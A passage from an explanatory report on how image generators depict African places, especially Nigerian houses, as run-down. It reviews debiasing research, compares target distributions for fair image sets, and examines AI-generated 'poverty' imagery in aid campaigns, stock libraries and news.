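The left-hand sum is small when every photograph has a generated picture close to it, and the right-hand sum is small when every generated picture is close to a photograph. A model that draws only rusty SUVs will have a large left-hand sum if the photographs include a red sedan. But this comparison needs photographs of whatever the user asks for, and does not yet work with arbitrary prompts. Its results also depend on who chose the photographs.

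### Better prompts that bring the stereotype back

The rewritten prompts in the table came from LLaMA 2, an open language model from Meta. Askari Hemmat and colleagues asked it to improve the template "object in region", using several sets of instructions. When they told it not to amplify geographic stereotypes, one of its examples was a traditional African mask on a rocky outcrop above a savannah in Kenya. When they asked only for clear, well-lit pictures of a single object, its reply included a cooking pot that "stands alone on the barren ground of Africa" and, for Europe, a modern black car on a highway.

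For the comparison with Dollar Street, the researchers instructed the language model to aim for a wide range of images, including "low- and middle-income households and disadvantaged and isolated areas". The model wrote a new template for an everyday object in a real-world setting. It left those words out of the template but repeated them when explaining what the template would achieve.

If the words had reached the image model, their effect would have depended on what it already drew. They might have added variety to a set of spotless European kitchens, but for a model that already draws most African cars dirty and rusty, they would have been a request for more of the same. The instruction was reasonable for a collection meant to include poor homes, but a remedy designed to match one set of photographs can strengthen the association between African places and disrepair when it is used elsewhere.

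Rewriting prompts can also overcorrect. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, used a language model to revise prompts such as "a photo of a Nigerian person" for DALL-E 3, Midjourney and a Stability AI model. The stereotype score fell by 61% for prompts about nationality and region. Some of that fall came from the method, because the rewriting followed the same checklist that GPT-4o then used to score the pictures. The new pictures were often more generic, and many of the 17 people interviewed found the stereotyped ones closer to what they had expected. The researchers recruited participants through Reddit, so these answers are better evidence of what internet users expect than of what Nigeria is like.

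### Retraining on local photographs

If the fault lies in the training pictures, adding better ones should reduce it. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) tried this with Stable Diffusion for Nigeria, China, Korea, India and Mexico. For each country, at least five people who had lived there for five years or more together supplied 150 to 200 captioned pictures. They used their own photographs or ones they found through Google, and covered both traditional and modern life.

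The researchers then retrained the model on these pictures. For each real photograph, the original model generated an image with the same layout, using a prompt that included the country's name. Training moved the new model's output towards the photograph and away from the stereotyped image. Because both had the same layout, the main difference left to learn was how the place looked.

The original model often drew "disheveled structures" when asked for a traditional building, and the retrained model drew fewer of them, though Liu and colleagues judged this by eye. Their survey is stronger evidence, although it covered more than buildings. Fifty-one people ranked pictures of their own country from four versions of the model. The average rank for avoiding stereotypes improved from 2.98 for the original to 1.91 for the fully retrained version (1 is best). The original model had the best CLIP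 score for matching the prompt, but the people surveyed ranked it last.

A few hundred pictures can therefore change what a model generates for a country's name. This supports the view that the choice of training pictures matters, but it does not show which pictures caused the original fault. The new pictures also change what the model is trained to produce. People who supply pictures to represent their country may leave out streets with broken drains, and Liu and colleagues treat a more modern look as an improvement in itself.

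*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) points out that finding enough pictures is harder for some countries than for others. Editing a finished picture to suit a country needs no retraining, but *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which included Nigeria in its tests, found that editing software often relied on superficial cues. The paper says developers should penalise shortcuts such as flags and generic colour schemes.

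More recent work suggests that retraining on real photographs may not carry over to new scenes. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for 16 countries. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original model's parameters and $\theta_c$ for those after retraining on country $c$, they used

$$\theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_c - \theta_0),$$

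so that $\alpha = 1$ applies the whole change and $\alpha = 0.7$ most of it. GPT-4o rated how exaggerated the pictures looked, from 1 to 5. The original model scored 2.28. Applying the whole change learned from real photographs raised this slightly, to 2.40, while 70% of it lowered the score to 1.94. A random change of similar size had almost no effect, so the improvement did depend on the photographs.

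But on activities left out of the retraining, the model with 70% of the change applied scored 2.42, compared with 2.35 for the original, and the overall score for cultural accuracy did not improve. This suggests that retraining on photographs of Nigerian houses might improve a model's images of houses but not of roads. Retraining on images from newer commercial models improved overall accuracy more, including for new activities, but it can also pass on those models' stereotypes. The ratings covered clothes, objects and scenes together and did not measure disrepair separately.

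### Four targets for "a house in Nigeria"

All these methods need a target, and the researchers often set it through their choice of photographs or scoring formula. Four targets are worth comparing: match how common each kind of house really is, show the whole range evenly, match what residents recognise, or avoid repeating a demeaning picture. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of Nigerian houses are well kept, 50% are scuffed but sound, and 20% are dilapidated. Suppose also that residents on average give the scuffed ones the highest marks for likeness. A set of 30 pictures would then look like this:

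| Target | Well kept | Scuffed but sound | Dilapidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match real frequencies | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Show the range evenly | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Match what residents recognise | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Avoid a demeaning picture | any number | any number | few or none |

Matching real frequencies is closest to what people usually mean by accuracy, and it resembles OpenAI's stated aim in 2022 for pictures of people. But it requires a count of houses by condition, which is missing, and it is little help in judging a single picture, since a fair random draw could produce any house that exists.

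Researchers who want images to show an even range of conditions don't need to count how many real buildings are in each condition. They only have to decide what should vary. *GeoDiv*'s diversity score rewards an even spread over its levels of upkeep. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to the user, who might ask for variety in "artistic style" or in what people are doing. A language model trained with the Vendi Score then writes several prompts that differ in that respect. Across four open image models, this more than doubled the requested variety, while the match to the original prompt fell by less than 2%. The study did not test place names, but a user could presumably ask for variety in the condition of the houses.

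But an even range shows rare things as often as common ones, so a third of the houses in the table are dilapidated when only a fifth should be. Variety can also contradict known facts. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* mentions pictures that showed the US Founding Fathers as racially diverse.

Residents can reject an image of a suburban American villa without housing statistics, but the images they rate highest show only one kind of house, as in the invented town. Their knowledge is also local. In the evaluation by Kiden and colleagues, the group's only German-speaking Swiss member consistently marked down pictures that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, while the French-speaking members didn't notice the mistake. Similarly, someone from Lagos could accept a house as typical of Kano when people in Kano would not.

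The aim of avoiding demeaning pictures is enough to rule out some sets of images, but not to choose among the rest. A set with 28 ruined houses out of 30 would fail even if someone argued that the average was right, because the harm lies in making ruin the usual meaning of "Nigeria". FLUX.1's near-perfect villas would pass, though they fail the other three targets. Whether a picture demeans anyone also depends on who is looking. The Ugandan and Swiss evaluators, for example, reacted differently to stereotypes of their countries.

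### Whether better-looking pictures hide poverty

One objection to a remedy that makes every house look new is that it hides real poverty. Many people live in houses that need repair, and a model that never draws such houses unless someone asks could also make housing problems look less urgent than they are. Barve and colleagues raise a related concern, arguing that efforts to reduce stereotypes should not obscure real social complexity.

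The usual reply is that the complaint is about what models draw by default, so a model may still draw a collapsing house when the user asks for one. Poor places also need not look run-down, as the Indian participant who described poor but clean villages pointed out. A model can therefore show a small, tin-roofed house on unpaved ground, with no cracks in its walls.

This only partly answers the objection, because most users accept the default. If the default is always a villa, they will see no poor houses. A mixed default would be better, showing some worn houses among the sound ones, at roughly the real rate if anyone has measured it. That works for a set of four or eight pictures but not for a single picture, so in that case the software could ask which kind of house the user wants.

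Researchers can partly test a correction without agreeing on what a correct image would be. They can ask for "a well-kept house in Nigeria" and "a run-down house in Nigeria", then do the same for the United States. A model should depict all four about equally well, since each prompt specifies the house's condition. If it fails mainly on the well-kept Nigerian house, it still associates Nigeria with run-down houses. If it fails mainly on the run-down Nigerian house, the correction is preventing users from getting an image they explicitly requested.

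## Use in aid, health and news, and effects on viewers

Aid and health organisations have long used photographs of poor places in their appeals, and some now generate images instead. A model that makes African settings look run-down by default may suit them, since a bare yard or a worn house fits the message of an appeal. In 2023, three researchers asked an image generator for a scene that such appeals rarely show.

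### Black doctors and white children

For a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health*, Arsenii Alenichev, Koen Peeters Grietens and Patricia Kingori tried to reverse two stock images of aid work, the white rescuer and the suffering Black child. According to Oxford's Ethox Centre, where Kingori works, they gave Midjourney 5.1 prompts such as "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism".

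Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes more than 350 pictures in which the children were almost always Black. Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of them. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children when asked for each separately. Prompts for traditional African healers helping white children produced 152 pictures, of which 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints and only one showed a Black healer with a white child.

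Some of these failures may have occurred because Midjourney applied "Black" to the children as well as the doctors, rather than because of a stereotype about who rescues whom. DALL-E 2 made a similar error when it applied "gold" to the fish as well as the ingot. Asking for white doctors and Black African children would help to test this. If Midjourney nearly always got that prompt right, poor handling of adjectives couldn't be the whole explanation.

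The team's prompts about HIV, such as "HIV patient receiving care", did not mention race, but 148 of the 150 patients in the images were Black. Most people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so an accurate set of images would also show mostly Black patients, but not 99%.

Alenichev told NPR that this was not a rigorous study, and the counts cover people, not buildings. Kingori said that the pictures gave no sense of modernity in Africa, and some showed giraffes or elephants beside the doctors. In the 2024 commentary by Alenichev and colleagues, the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" produced an image with an elephant as the doctor.

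The same NPR report describes a case closer to the "fancy house" prompts. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway" and got images of people who looked tattered and poor. He then supplied about 40 pictures, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, and Midjourney produced the images of well-dressed older Africans he wanted.

In *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (Africa Is a Country, 2024), Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens also describe prompts that named no African place. When they asked Midjourney 5.2 for a "British slave trader", 96 of 100 pictures showed Black people as the traders. For "British slave owner", 81 showed Black people as the owners, in wealthier surroundings than the traders. The pictures badly distort history, but they suggest that Midjourney could give Black people rich surroundings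 when another word in the prompt implied wealth.

### Poverty pictures in campaigns and stock libraries

The World Health Organization (WHO) used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco campaign in 2023. One picture showed a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". WHO told NPR that it had used AI to avoid exposing real children to tobacco products or stigmatising them. It agreed that generated images can spread stereotypes.

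Other organisations gave similar reasons. *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025), a Guardian investigation, reported that the Dutch arm of Plan International had used generated pictures of girls in a 2023 campaign against child marriage. Plan said it had wanted to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls, but that it now advises against using AI to depict individual children. The UN had posted a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence, including the testimony of a woman from Burundi. It removed the video after the Guardian asked about it, and called it an improper use of AI. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Amnesty International had earlier illustrated police violence in Colombia with labelled AI images. Amnesty said it had not wanted to expose real protesters, but withdrew the images after criticism.

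Cost is another reason to use AI images. Alenichev and colleagues point out that a photographer's work on one shoot can cost thousands of dollars, while an AI picture takes minutes and needs nobody's consent. An ethical-imagery specialist told Down that cuts in US funding had added to the financial pressure. But when Bracegirdle (2026) surveyed 116 people about charities' use of AI for *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone*, the most common reason they gave for using AI images was privacy. Charity Digital reports that 16.4% of those surveyed (about 19 people) used AI images, and that 56% of these users (only about ten people) did not consistently label them.

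Charities generate pictures to protect privacy and save money, but neither reason requires showing cracked earth. A generated picture of a girl in a tidy classroom would protect a real girl's identity just as well. Either the charity asked for a poor setting or the model added one, and outsiders would need to see the prompt to know which.

Bracegirdle recommends publishing prompts for a similar reason. Alenichev has questioned whether that would address the cause of the problem. Sadki (2026) reports that he argued photographers in global health had themselves worked for decades as a "generative engine", trained on past images and guided by a written brief. If he is right, a less biased image model would change little as long as charities kept asking for the same scenes.

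The largest collection of campaign images comes from David Girling and Deborah Adesina at the University of East Anglia, who analysed 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images. Nearly 70% of all the images looked like photographs, and 85% carried a label. The published totals are by theme, so they don't show how many images depicted Africa or how many included run-down buildings.

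Charities can also buy such pictures ready-made. Down found dozens of them on the stock-photo sites Adobe Stock and Freepik by searching for words such as "poverty". One caption described Asian children swimming in a river full of waste, and another described a white volunteer treating Black children in an African village. Adobe sold a licence for either picture for about £60.

Critics call such material "poverty porn", pictures that exploit suffering to win attention or money. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) describes the generated pictures as "poverty porn 2.0". Adobe declined to comment to the Guardian. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said that responsibility lay with the people who use the images, and that a platform can do nothing if customers want a certain kind of picture. But he also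 said that Freepik had made its pictures of lawyers and chief executives more diverse, so the company can evidently influence what customers find.

### Shoppers and refugees in news images

Newsrooms have similar reasons to generate pictures, especially when they can't send a photographer. In *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) used DALL-E 3 to generate 1,200 images on seven news topics, including poverty, migration and global health. The prompt "shopper" typically produced Western men in shopping malls, but adding "African" moved the scene to a traditional rural shopping street.

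Elhosary saw a similar contrast in pictures of poverty, which showed urban settings for the West and rural, slum-like ones elsewhere. A prompt about the Syrian refugee crisis produced a man holding his child in a dusty place, while the same prompt about Ukraine produced a mother in clean, orderly surroundings. Of these descriptions, "slum-like" is the closest to "run-down".

The study's effective sample is smaller than 1,200 images because the four images for each prompt were nearly identical. Of the 300 prompts, 230 were follow-ups that Elhosary wrote after seeing stereotypes in earlier results, so the overall percentages don't show what a journalist would normally get. The study also has no count of rural settings for the African prompts. DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts, which may have added the rural street to the text before the model generated any image.

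### How donors respond

Most research on audiences tests whether people mind that a picture is artificial, not whether they mind how a place looks. Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals, ran two such tests in 2023. On Reddit, it paired photographs by its own team with unlabelled Midjourney images. Charity Right's *AI vs Team* (2023) gives these counts:

| Pictures | Times shown | Clicks | Printed click rate | Rate from the counts |
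|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney images | 486,901 | 723 | 0.21% | 0.15% |
| Team photographs | 342,247 | 815 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

The printed click rate for the AI images, 0.21%, is wrong. The charity probably divided their 723 clicks by the 342,247 times the photographs were shown. With the correct total, people clicked on the photographs about 60% more often than on the AI images. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but Reddit may have shown the two sets to different kinds of users, and the charity had deliberately left mistakes in the AI images.

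The other test, on Meta's platforms, compared a photograph of a girl in Sudan with an AI version of the same scene. Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, reports that the two versions raised almost identical sums, but does not give the amounts or the number of donors. Because both versions had the same setting, the test could not show how donors respond to a poorer or better-kept one.

People seem less willing to give when they know that a picture is artificial, according to New Neuromarketing's summary of experiments in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023). Even a good motive for using AI did not remove the effect, except in an emergency when the charity seemed to have no alternative.

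In a YouGov survey of 2,097 people in the UK, 69% opposed AI-made fictional stories or images of the kinds of people a charity helps, and 12% found them acceptable (Civil Society, *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds*, 2026). In a survey described in *Wise Giving Wednesday*, 55% said that an appeal with AI images would discourage them from giving if no staff member had checked it for accuracy.

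Charity Right told the public about the AI images only after its campaigns had ended, so its results don't contradict these surveys. Generated pictures may raise as much money as photographs as long as viewers mistake them for photographs, which gives charities a reason not to label them.

Labels did not prevent criticism in the East Anglia study. Of more than 400 public comments, 141 were about ethics or authenticity and 122 about the quality of the images, while only 80 discussed the cause. The study did not measure donations, and people who comment online may differ from those who donate. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), advice from Bond, a network of British aid organisations, recommends illustrations that nobody could mistake for photographs, because audiences tend to respond better to them.

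### What pictures do to beliefs

An experiment published in *Nature* in 2024 offers some of the best evidence that stereotyped pictures can change beliefs. According to Science News Explores, one group saw pictures of men and women in stereotypical roles, a second read biased text and a third saw no biased material. Three days later, the group that had seen the pictures had stronger gender biases than before, but the other two groups did not.

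The experiment concerned gender, so it cannot show how a run-down street affects beliefs about Nigeria. The effect on viewers could be smaller the better they know Nigeria. No published experiment seems to have measured how generated pictures of African places in varying condition affect viewers' attitudes, donations or travel plans. The same design would work, with one group seeing worn houses, another a realistic mixture and a third none. Afterwards, participants could estimate how many Nigerian homes are in disrepair and say whether they would visit or invest there.

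Insult is the harm with the most direct evidence. Ugandan reviewers called most of Gemini's pictures of their country demeaning, and South Asian participants objected to images of shabby houses and dirty villages. Elhosary also cites research in which exoticised AI images of India harmed how Indians saw themselves.

There is also evidence that AI imagery can make people doubt real appeals. Novak (2025), in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, describes Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Social media users decided he was AI-generated, partly because of odd words on his blanket, and kept saying so despite the proof he posted. This case shows only that the same could happen to someone appealing from an African country.

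Generated pictures of Africa may cause economic harm. One Ugandan evaluator feared that the pictures would keep tourists away, and Bond reports critics' concern that AI images threaten the livelihoods of local photographers and filmmakers. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured lost visits, trade or commissions from them.

### Generated pictures in later training data

Alenichev also warned, in Down's report, that biased pictures could spread across the web and end up in the training data of later models. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) cites research by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who found that people had uploaded 300 million AI images in three years. Photographers had taken 20 years to upload as many real ones. Adobe has denied reports that nearly half of its stock library is AI-generated.

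Whether this would make African houses look more run-down depends on which pictures people publish. Suppose that a share $t$ of the existing training pictures of a country's houses show worn ones, and that generated pictures, of which a share $g$ show worn houses, come to make up a share $s$ of the new collection. The share of worn houses then changes by

$$s(g-t).$$

If 80% of the existing pictures and 95% of the generated ones show worn houses, and generated pictures make up a tenth of the new collection, the share showing worn houses rises from 80% to 81.5%. The share would stay the same if the generated pictures showed worn houses as often as the existing ones, and adding FLUX.1's pictures of spotless villas would lower it.

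A charity or stock-photo seller could also raise $g$ by publishing only the poorest-looking results, even if the model drew worn houses no more often than they appear in its training data. No one seems to have measured $s$ or $g$ for houses in any African country.

Developers could also leave generated pictures out of training data. IBT's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* notes that the pictures IBT found on stock sites were clearly marked as AI. Developers could use those labels to filter the pictures out, but this would be harder once a charity had bought a picture and reposted it without the label.
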